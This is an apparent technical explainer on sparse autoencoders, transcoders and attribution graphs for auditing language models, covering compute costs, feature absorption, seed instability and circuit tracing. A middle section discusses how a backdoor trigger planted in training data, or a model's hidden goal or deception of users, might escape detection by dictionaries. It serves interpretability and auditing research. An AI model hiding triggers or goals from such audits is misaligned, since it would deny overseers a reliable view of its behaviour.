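The experiment behind this rule doesn't show whether choosing better training text would let a dictionary capture rare concepts with less compute. The text used to train the dictionaries was very similar to the text used to train Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. A dictionary might lack a latent for a rare concept because it was trained on too few examples, in which case better text would help. Or Sonnet might represent the concept too weakly for a dictionary to separate it,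 in which case better text might not help much.

Several latents can also encode a concept together, so a dictionary may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Someone scrolling through a list of latents probably wouldn't notice that combination unless they knew to look for it, and steering the model with those latents would affect other cities too.

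### A billion latents on Kimi K2

The cost formulas give a rough idea of what it would take to train the billion living latents that the frequency rule requires for a concept found once in a billion tokens. The estimate is for one layer of Kimi K2 and assumes the following:

- The frequency rule, which Anthropic measured on Claude 3 Sonnet, also holds for K2.
- Every one of the billion latents is alive.
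- Training uses sparse kernels.
- A million latents need 3 billion tokens, and each token is used once.

The last assumption sets the amount of data for a dictionary of a million latents, but not how that amount grows for larger dictionaries. The table has one column for data that grows in proportion to the number of latents, and another for the slower growth Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4.

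| | Data proportional to width | Data growing as width to the power 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 trillion | 270 billion |
| Running K2 | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Training the dictionary | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total, relative to K2's pretraining | 14 times | 1.3 times |
| GPU-hours to train the dictionary | 105 million | 9.3 million |

At the GPU speed and prices used earlier for Goodfire's run, training the dictionary would cost $210 million to $315 million if the data grew proportionally, or $19 million to $28 million with the slower growth. Either way, training would need 230 TB of memory, the capacity of about 2,900 GPUs with 80 GB each.

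The higher estimate is probably better for rare concepts. The slower growth describes how much data a dictionary needs before its error stops falling, and common features account for most of that error. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 270 times in 270 billion tokens and 3,000 times in 3 trillion. Nobody has shown that 270 examples are enough for a latent to form among a billion others. A billion latents is also about 60 times the width of OpenAI's largest dictionary, so the slower trend may well not hold at that size.

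Dead latents could greatly increase the compute required. If 65% died, as in Anthropic's widest dictionary, a billion living latents would require 2.9 billion in total, and the compute would rise from 14 times K2's pretraining compute to about 40 times. At OpenAI's rate of 7%, it would barely change. Even before allowing for dead latents, training dictionaries for all 61 layers would take about 870 times the pretraining compute with proportional data, or 77 times with the slower data growth. Anthropic's 2024 claim about compute therefore looks right for a dictionary of this design, even on the more favourable assumption.

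### Which safety-relevant concepts are this rare

Many of the concepts safety researchers have looked for are common in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found latents for unsafe code, sycophantic praise and secrecy in their 1-million-latent dictionary. Their examples for biological weapons, sudden betrayal, and hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment came from the 34-million-latent dictionary, although smaller dictionaries might have had them too. Because people often write about all of these things, an auditor who only needs to know whether a model is representing something like betrayal may not need a wider dictionary than the ones from 2024.

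Specific knowledge is more likely to be rare than general knowledge, so a dictionary is more likely to miss it. A dictionary may have a latent for biological weapons but none for a particular step in making one pathogen more transmissible, just as Anthropic's dictionary had latents for some London boroughs but not others. This matters if an auditor wants to know exactly what a model can help with, or to remove one dangerous piece of knowledge while keeping the rest of what the model knows about biology.

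A backdoor trigger could be rarer still. If someone planted a trigger phrase 1,000 times in K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens, it would appear on average once every 15.5 billion tokens. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would need 15.5 billion living latents to have a 50% chance of containing one for the trigger. If its training data grew in proportion to its width, training that dictionary on one layer would take about 3,400 times K2's pretraining compute.

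No one is going to do that, and it might not work, because the model could recognise the trigger through a combination of common features. Looking for the behaviour the trigger causes is more promising. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, a latent for insecure code should become active, and narrow dictionaries already have one. But that latent only becomes active this way when the trigger is in the prompt, so the auditor has to find the trigger some other way.

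Other concepts are rare only because of the text researchers train dictionaries on. Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A concept like "the assistant is misleading the user" might be very rare in web pages but very common in transcripts of a model that deceives people. Changing the text makes more sense for such a concept than adding a billion latents.

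### Dictionaries for a chosen domain

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this idea on small models. They started with an ordinary dictionary and a small sample of text from the domain of interest. They used a retrieval model to search a large collection of general text for passages similar to the sample, then briefly trained the dictionary further on those passages without changing its width.

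For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from general web text. They used these to adapt a dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four GPUs. At the same sparsity, this dictionary's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions on physics text less than those of a dictionary with extra training on general text. The advantage also held on physics questions written in a different style. Training repeatedly on the original sample worked less well, because the dictionary began to fit the format of the papers instead of their content.

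The physics dictionary also covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in the physics papers, many of them physics terms. Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that at least one latent promotes most strongly as the model's next word. The language model was the same for both dictionaries, so this suggests that a dictionary can lack a rare concept because of its own training text, and not only because the model represents the concept weakly. The evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without standing for the concept.

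Their second experiment tested whether a specialised dictionary is more useful for changing a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then ablated latents related to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set. For the specialised version, they adapted the dictionaries in every layer using 8 million tokens, retrieved with just five example biographies. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group it did worst on, such as female professors, which was 24.4% before any ablation.

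| Dictionary | Latents | After ablation | After ablation and retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

After ablation, the specialised dictionary with 4,096 latents did slightly better than the general one with 32,768, which is eight times as wide. At full width, specialising made a large difference at first, but retraining the classifier shrank the gap to half a percentage point.

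Gender is also not a rare concept, so this experiment doesn't test whether specialised dictionaries find rare ones. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled examples from the balanced set to choose which latents to ablate. An auditor investigating an unknown problem wouldn't have those labels.

Even within a domain, ordinary training favours the most common concepts, because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues tried replacing the average with a tilted loss:

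$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\text{mean of } e^{\,t \times \text{loss}}\right)$$

When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is 3.7 with *t* at 1 and 4.9 with *t* at 10. Training then concentrates on the example the dictionary reconstructs worst, which is often a rare one. In a test on a tiny model, the tilted loss reduced the largest errors and slightly increased the average error.

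The tilted loss also made the physics latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which new passages would activate that latent. Its predictions were more accurate for the dictionary trained with the tilted loss than for the others. Specialising without the tilted loss did not improve results on this test. But the tilted loss takes more compute and can make training unstable.

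If these results carried over to a large model, the compute saved could be enormous. For example, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text, but only in a field that makes up one ten-thousandth of that text, appears once in 100,000 tokens within the field. If the frequency rule applies to the dictionary's own training text, 100,000 living latents would be enough for an even chance of finding the concept. At 3,000 tokens per latent, this takes 300 million tokens from the field, which K2 could process in about 48 GPU-hours. Training the dictionary would add very little compute.

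With a retrieval model of 100 million parameters, finding those tokens would take about 30 times as many FLOPs as running K2 on them, because the search would have to cover about 3 trillion tokens of general text. One search index could serve every field, though, and the total would be only about 0.02% of K2's pretraining compute, while the billion-latent dictionary would take 14 times the pretraining compute.

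Someone has to choose the field first. An auditor worried about biological weapons can easily collect sample text, but one looking for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of has no sample to start from and would have to cover everything. Even that might be feasible. For one layer, training 10,000 dictionaries with 100,000 latents each, one for every ten-thousandth of the text, would take about 7% of K2's pretraining compute. But many latents in each dictionary would represent grammar and other things found in every field, so the total number of distinct concepts would be far below a billion. A concept spread thinly over many fields would be as rare in each dictionary's text as in the whole, and with only 100,000 latents each, the dictionaries would probably all miss it.

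## Errors that more compute does not remove

The cost estimates for Kimi K2 assume that each added latent represents a new concept, but often it doesn't. Training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, which isn't the same as finding the concepts the language model uses. Several faults come from this mismatch, and some get worse as the dictionary widens.

### Splitting and absorption

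Claude 3 Sonnet's eleven San Francisco latents are an example of feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a token. It uses dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. A classifier had to recognise the letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. If the second latent helps a lot, the concept has split. This happened with L but not with N. L would split this way if one latent covered the capital letter and another the lowercase. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, which have fewer latents active on each token.

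Splitting is mostly a nuisance, because someone who finds one of the latents a feature has split into can search for the others. Absorption is worse for an auditor. In absorption, a general latent stays at zero on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent represents the general feature on those inputs instead.

Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), "lion" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation on the token "lion" is (1, 1). Two latents with those directions reconstruct it at strength 1 each, for a total strength of 2. If the lion latent's direction moves to (0.71, 0.71), that latent alone can reconstruct the activation at strength 1.41, which is just as accurate and has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" latent that is active on "lamp" and "lemon" but not on "lion".

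In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. An auditor watching a latent for deception might miss an insurance fraud because the dictionary also has a latent for insurance fraud. Wider dictionaries have more specific latents, so they create more of these exceptions, and *A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. More varied data doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, absorption rose slightly in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents as the number of unique activations grew.

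### Error that width leaves behind

"Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data" fits a curve for dictionaries with 32 active latents on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, in which explained variance levels off at 0.76 as dictionary width and training data increase. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 also levels off, at an error of 0.09. The 0.76 limit depends on sparsity, since a JumpReLU dictionary with about 100 active latents reached 0.763 on the same layer with only 32,000 latents in total.

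Researchers call the part of activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained "dark matter." *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, which splits the error into a part the map predicts and a remainder. If a dictionary lacks a latent for earthquakes, the earthquake part of the activation stays in the error, and a linear map can predict it because it lies along a fixed direction.

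Other errors are not linear in the activation. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 drops a feature of strength 1 but keeps a feature of strength 3 in full. The error is 0 when the feature is absent, 1 at strength 1, and 0 at strength 3, and no linear function fits all three values.

Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a map from activations to SAE error on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. When dictionaries were widened with the number of active latents held fixed, the part of the error it couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma models. It shrank a little in some other layers. Wider and narrower dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

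This nonlinear error could still consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn, so Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These small gaps are weak evidence that the nonlinear error does not consist of missing features.

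A slower, more thorough search for the best latents on each activation reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error. This error damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

### When a concept is a curve

Language models represent some concepts with more than a single direction. For example, they represent the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle, as points around a circle. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer concepts.

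In one experiment, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents were trained on points around a circle. Four latents, pointing east, north, west and south, can reconstruct every point exactly, but a point to the north-east needs two of them at strength 0.71 each. On a circle of radius 1, the total strength needed for exact reconstruction averages 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight evenly spaced latents, and 1.01 with 24. The extra latents lower the loss by covering the circle more finely, but they don't represent any new concept.

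Whether training would use latents this way depends on how much they could reduce the loss elsewhere. Suppose the circular concept appears on one token in 100, and another latent would cut the loss on those tokens by 0.001. That latent would reduce the average loss by 0.00001 per token. If missing a concept entirely adds 1 to the loss on a token where it appears, a latent for a concept found once in a million tokens would reduce the average loss by at most 0.000001, so training would use the latent for the circular concept instead.

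The paper turns this into a general model. The *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1+α</sup>, and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>β</sup>. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, *N*. If β is smaller,

$$\text{features found} \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the share of latents that find something new falls towards zero. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. A dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

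Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real models, because they don't know α or β. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing rates decline across Gemma Scope latents. That range looks like a slip, since the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative in their formula. Their other estimate of α, from the scaling laws of language models, is 0.07 to 0.34.

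To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, which gives a β of about 0.05. With the second range for α, that would be a fairly mild problem, because ten times as many latents would find between 6 and 10 times as many features.

Severe tiling, where an SAE uses many latents to cover a single feature, might not be a problem at all. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be strong or weak, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, and it is probably their best argument against severe tiling. They also looked for tightly packed latents in Gemma Scope and found few. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a nearly identical neighbour,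 but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were dead.

Later work did find some tiling in a real model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, colours and temperature. The SAEs spread each manifold over more latents than its dimensions required. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. The experiment doesn't show how many rarer concepts the SAEs missed because of this tiling.

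### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If an SAE found the model's own features, training it with a different seed should produce mostly the same features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. A pair counted as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

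Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear explanations, so a single autoencoder misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, but wider autoencoders overlapped less.

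Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on GPT-2 with 96 seeds and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With training on up to 10 billion tokens, the second group shrank but levelled off at around 8% of latents.

Those unstable latents tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. This is reassuring about ordinary text but less so for an audit, because a rare concept that matters only in one dangerous situation has little effect on average loss.

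The unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. Two people can likewise describe the same positions in a field using different directions, one measuring distances east and north, the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features. The features confined to a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others reappeared almost every time.

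### Tests against random networks

A plausible explanation for a latent is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing, can still produce latents with plausible explanations. Gerasimov's group found the same with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Agreement between seeds did distinguish the random GPT-2 from the trained one, because a much lower share of its latents were stable across seeds.

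Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionaries in two other ways. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. Four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common.

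The second test used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. It compared normally trained SAEs with restricted ones. One restricted version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder weights at random values. A less strict version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

| Test | Normal training | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
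|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Classifying text from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU and the others are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens. The editing test might require using an SAE to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

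These results are more damaging for the benchmarks than for SAEs. The softer version does nearly as well as normal training, but it isn't very random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 60% as long as the whole direction. For comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully random versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so normal training learns something useful.

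The classification test barely separates trained SAEs from random ones, because among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. OpenAI's classification tasks are therefore weaker evidence for wide dictionaries than they appear. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

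### Changing the training or the goal

Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to reduce splitting and absorption. These SAEs contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If the "starts with L" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "lion" latent is only in a larger one, the smallest must represent the L in "lion" without the "lion" latent. Training therefore encourages the "starts with L" latent to stay active on "lion".

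The Matryoshka design does not fix every error. It was one of the designs that recovered 7% to 9% of the artificial features. It found slightly more of the moderately common features than the others did, but missed some of the most common ones. It was also among the designs that spread manifolds over too many latents in Llama.

End-to-end training runs the rest of the language model on the reconstructed activation and compares the output with the original output, rather than only comparing the two activations. This should favour latents that affect the model's behaviour. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training results were robust to the random seed, but it compared only two seeds.

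For a dictionary halfway through the network, end-to-end training roughly doubles the compute needed to run the model, because the later layers have to run again and pass gradients back. Researchers can avoid most of the extra compute by training normally and using the end-to-end objective only for a short fine-tuning at the end. Both versions still reward using few latents, so both still encourage absorption.

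A third response is to stop treating single latents as the unit of analysis. Bhalla and colleagues argue that seed disagreement should be expected if concepts are manifolds, because there are many valid ways to tile the same curve. They grouped latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Without using labels, they recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. But latents that respond to several things blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround until someone designs a better kind of dictionary.

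Paulo and Belrose conclude, more modestly, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the model's features. That is enough for many purposes. For example, if an auditor finds a latent for insecure code and shows that changing the latent changes the code, the finding holds even if a dictionary trained with another seed would have divided the concept differently.

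The absence of a latent is much weaker evidence. If one dictionary has no latent for deceiving users, an auditor can't conclude that the model has no such concept. The concept might be missing from the dictionary by chance, absorbed into more specific latents, spread over a manifold, or left in the reconstruction error. Anyone hoping to certify that a model will never lie would need something closer to a complete list of its concepts.

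### What compute can still buy

Training with more seeds is a good use of compute because it reduces the role of chance, but it won't correct absorption, which the training objective favors in every run. If a concept gets its own latent in one run out of 20, the chance of finding it is 37% with nine runs and 99% with 96. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different seeds, removed duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

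Sweeping sparsity can show which results depend on it. No single setting is best for everything, because allowing more active latents reduces absorption and nonlinear error but makes TopK dictionaries less reproducible. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share rose from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80. Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE. A JumpReLU dictionary with 58 active latents had an unstable share of only 3% and explained almost as much variance as TopK did with 64.

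This would be affordable even on a very large model. Nine seeds at each of five sparsity levels make 45 dictionaries. If each had a million latents and all were trained on the same stored activations from one layer of Kimi K2, they would take about 5,200 GPU-hours in total, or $10,000 to $16,000 at the earlier prices. The work would use about 0.07% as many FLOPs as K2's pretraining. Its share of GPU time would probably be several times larger, because the GPU-hour estimate assumes the speed of Goodfire's activation collection, and pretraining usually runs more efficiently. Repeating the work on a randomly initialised copy of K2 would double the cost and provide a control that most SAE studies lack.

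Some of the compute should go to testing the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up such a test on artificial data, with 35 trained SAEs covering five designs and seven sparsity levels. It adds three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. If a benchmark can't rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones, a better score on it doesn't justify training a wider SAE.

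## Covering every layer and tracing computation between them

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues with "Austin". A dictionary at one middle layer might have an active latent for Texas, which would show that the model represents Texas there, but not whether it got Texas from Dallas or used Texas to get Austin. The model could have memorised the whole sentence and represented Texas as a side effect. Distinguishing these possibilities takes dictionaries at several layers and a way to measure how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones.

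A single feature can also extend over many layers. In many models, residual stream activations grow with depth, so later information would drown out earlier information unless each layer kept amplifying it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports this growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Dictionaries trained separately on each layer then learn a new latent for the same feature at every layer, which makes one repeated feature look like a long chain of steps.

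### A dictionary for every layer

The most direct approach is to train a separate SAE at every point of interest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) did this for Google's 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. At each layer, it has one SAE for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. It covers only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

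The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, although many of the latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training the suite used over 20% of GPT-3's roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 2% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, although the suite covers much smaller models than Kimi K2.

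Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 PiB of activations, nearly 700 times as much as Goodfire collected from one layer of K2. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. This favours storage when researchers want to retrain dictionaries with new settings, but not when disk space is short or the settings are known in advance.

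*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trained transcoders (a relative of the SAE) for every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base. It ran the model during training and kept only a buffer of activations from 163,840 tokens, which takes about 97 GB at two bytes per number. Storing activations for all 3.2 billion training tokens would have taken about 1.9 PB.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released it in December 2025, after storing about 110 PB of data and training more than a trillion parameters. For the chat versions of Gemma, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries on the models' own responses to real prompts, which are the kind of text an auditor cares about.

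Covering every layer left less compute for width. At most layers the widest dictionary has 256,000 latents, and only four layers in each model have a dictionary with a million. By Anthropic's frequency rule, the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary could find concepts almost 50 times rarer than a dictionary with 256,000 latents, but it covered only one layer.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A full set of SAEs still doesn't show how one latent leads to another. The MLP block between two points in the residual stream contains thousands of neurons, and each responds nonlinearly to its total input. So the effect of a "Dallas" latent on a "Texas" latent through those neurons depends on everything else active at the time.

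A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP block. It has the same two halves as an SAE, but it takes the block's input *x* and predicts the block's output *y*:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here *f* lists the strengths of the latents and σ is an activation function such as JumpReLU. The columns of *W<sub>dec</sub>* are the latents' decoder vectors. Training minimises |*y* − *ŷ*|² while keeping few latents active. Because the latents replace the neurons, one can calculate directly how much a latent in one layer contributes to the input of a latent in a later layer.

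Part of an MLP block's computation is roughly linear, and using latents for that part is wasteful. A skip transcoder instead models it by adding a linear term, *W<sub>skip</sub> x*, to the prediction. This reduced the error at a given sparsity in McDougall and colleagues' tests.

A crosscoder deals with features that extend over several layers. It is an SAE that reads the activations of several layers together and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of latents:

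$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\,f + b^{\ell}$$

Each crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer, so one latent for Copenhagen can replace a dozen single-layer ones. In the general form, a latent could use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one, so this form is useless for tracing causes. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 are "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. They cover four layers of each model. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to compare them.

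### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the two ideas. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In a model with *L* layers,

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> lists the strengths of the latents that read layer ℓ. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the MLP outputs, plus a sparsity penalty.

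As the second formula shows, CLTs are large because they need a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which makes *L*(*L* + 1)/2 matrices. Doubling the number of layers, with the same number of latents in each, roughly quadruples the parameters and the training compute. This is probably why Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. If a CLT for the 27-billion-parameter model had as many latents per layer as the largest CLT for the 1-billion-parameter model, it would have about 25 times as many weights.

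With *F* latents in total, activations of *D* numbers and *T* training tokens, the usual 6 FLOP per weight gives

$$\text{training a CLT} \approx 3(L+3)\,FDT$$

compared with 12*FDT* for SAEs or ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues published two estimates, which are about 5% lower than this formula gives.

| Model | Latents | Tokens | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
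| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the second would cost roughly $7,700 to $11,500. Both estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed and that the software doesn't skip inactive latents.

Sparse kernels help a CLT much more than an SAE, because nearly all of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. McDougall and colleagues used these kernels to make compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square. The number of parameters still grew with the square, so they split the decoder weights across many devices. They also saved time by starting each CLT from SAEs or transcoders they had already trained, leaving out latents that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

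The extra weights seem worth it. On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute and no sparse kernels, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on the others.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a replacement model, which replaces every MLP block with the CLT's predictions and leaves the attention blocks unchanged. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded cases where the original predicted the next token with high confidence.

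Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers next correct the replacement for a single prompt. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their original values, along with the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream before each block. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

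The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active latent at each token, each correction and each likely output token. Because everything between the latents is now fixed, the effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

*a<sub>s</sub>* is the strength of the source latent *s*, and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* measures how well the output of *s*, after the fixed attention has moved it between tokens, matches what the target *t* reads. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the activation function. For example, an input of 2.8 to "say Austin" might consist of 1.5 from "Texas", 1.0 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from a correction. One backward pass through the model, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives all the edges into one node.

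A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is then the sum over all paths, where each path counts as the product of its edges. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from "say Austin" and 30% from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, more than twice its direct effect. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges, this formula covers every path at once:

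$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. They then manually group nodes with similar roles. To test the result, they suppress a group in the original model and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

This test is weaker than it sounds for neighbouring groups because, with attention fixed, a direct edge from one latent to another is almost certain to show up in the experiment. The test is more informative about whether the effect continues to the next step and to the output.

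### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For Haiku, Anthropic trained a CLT with 30 million latents on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 latents were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Anthropic did not publish the CLT's cost. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

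The graph for the Dallas prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step matters, although the shortcut also contributes.

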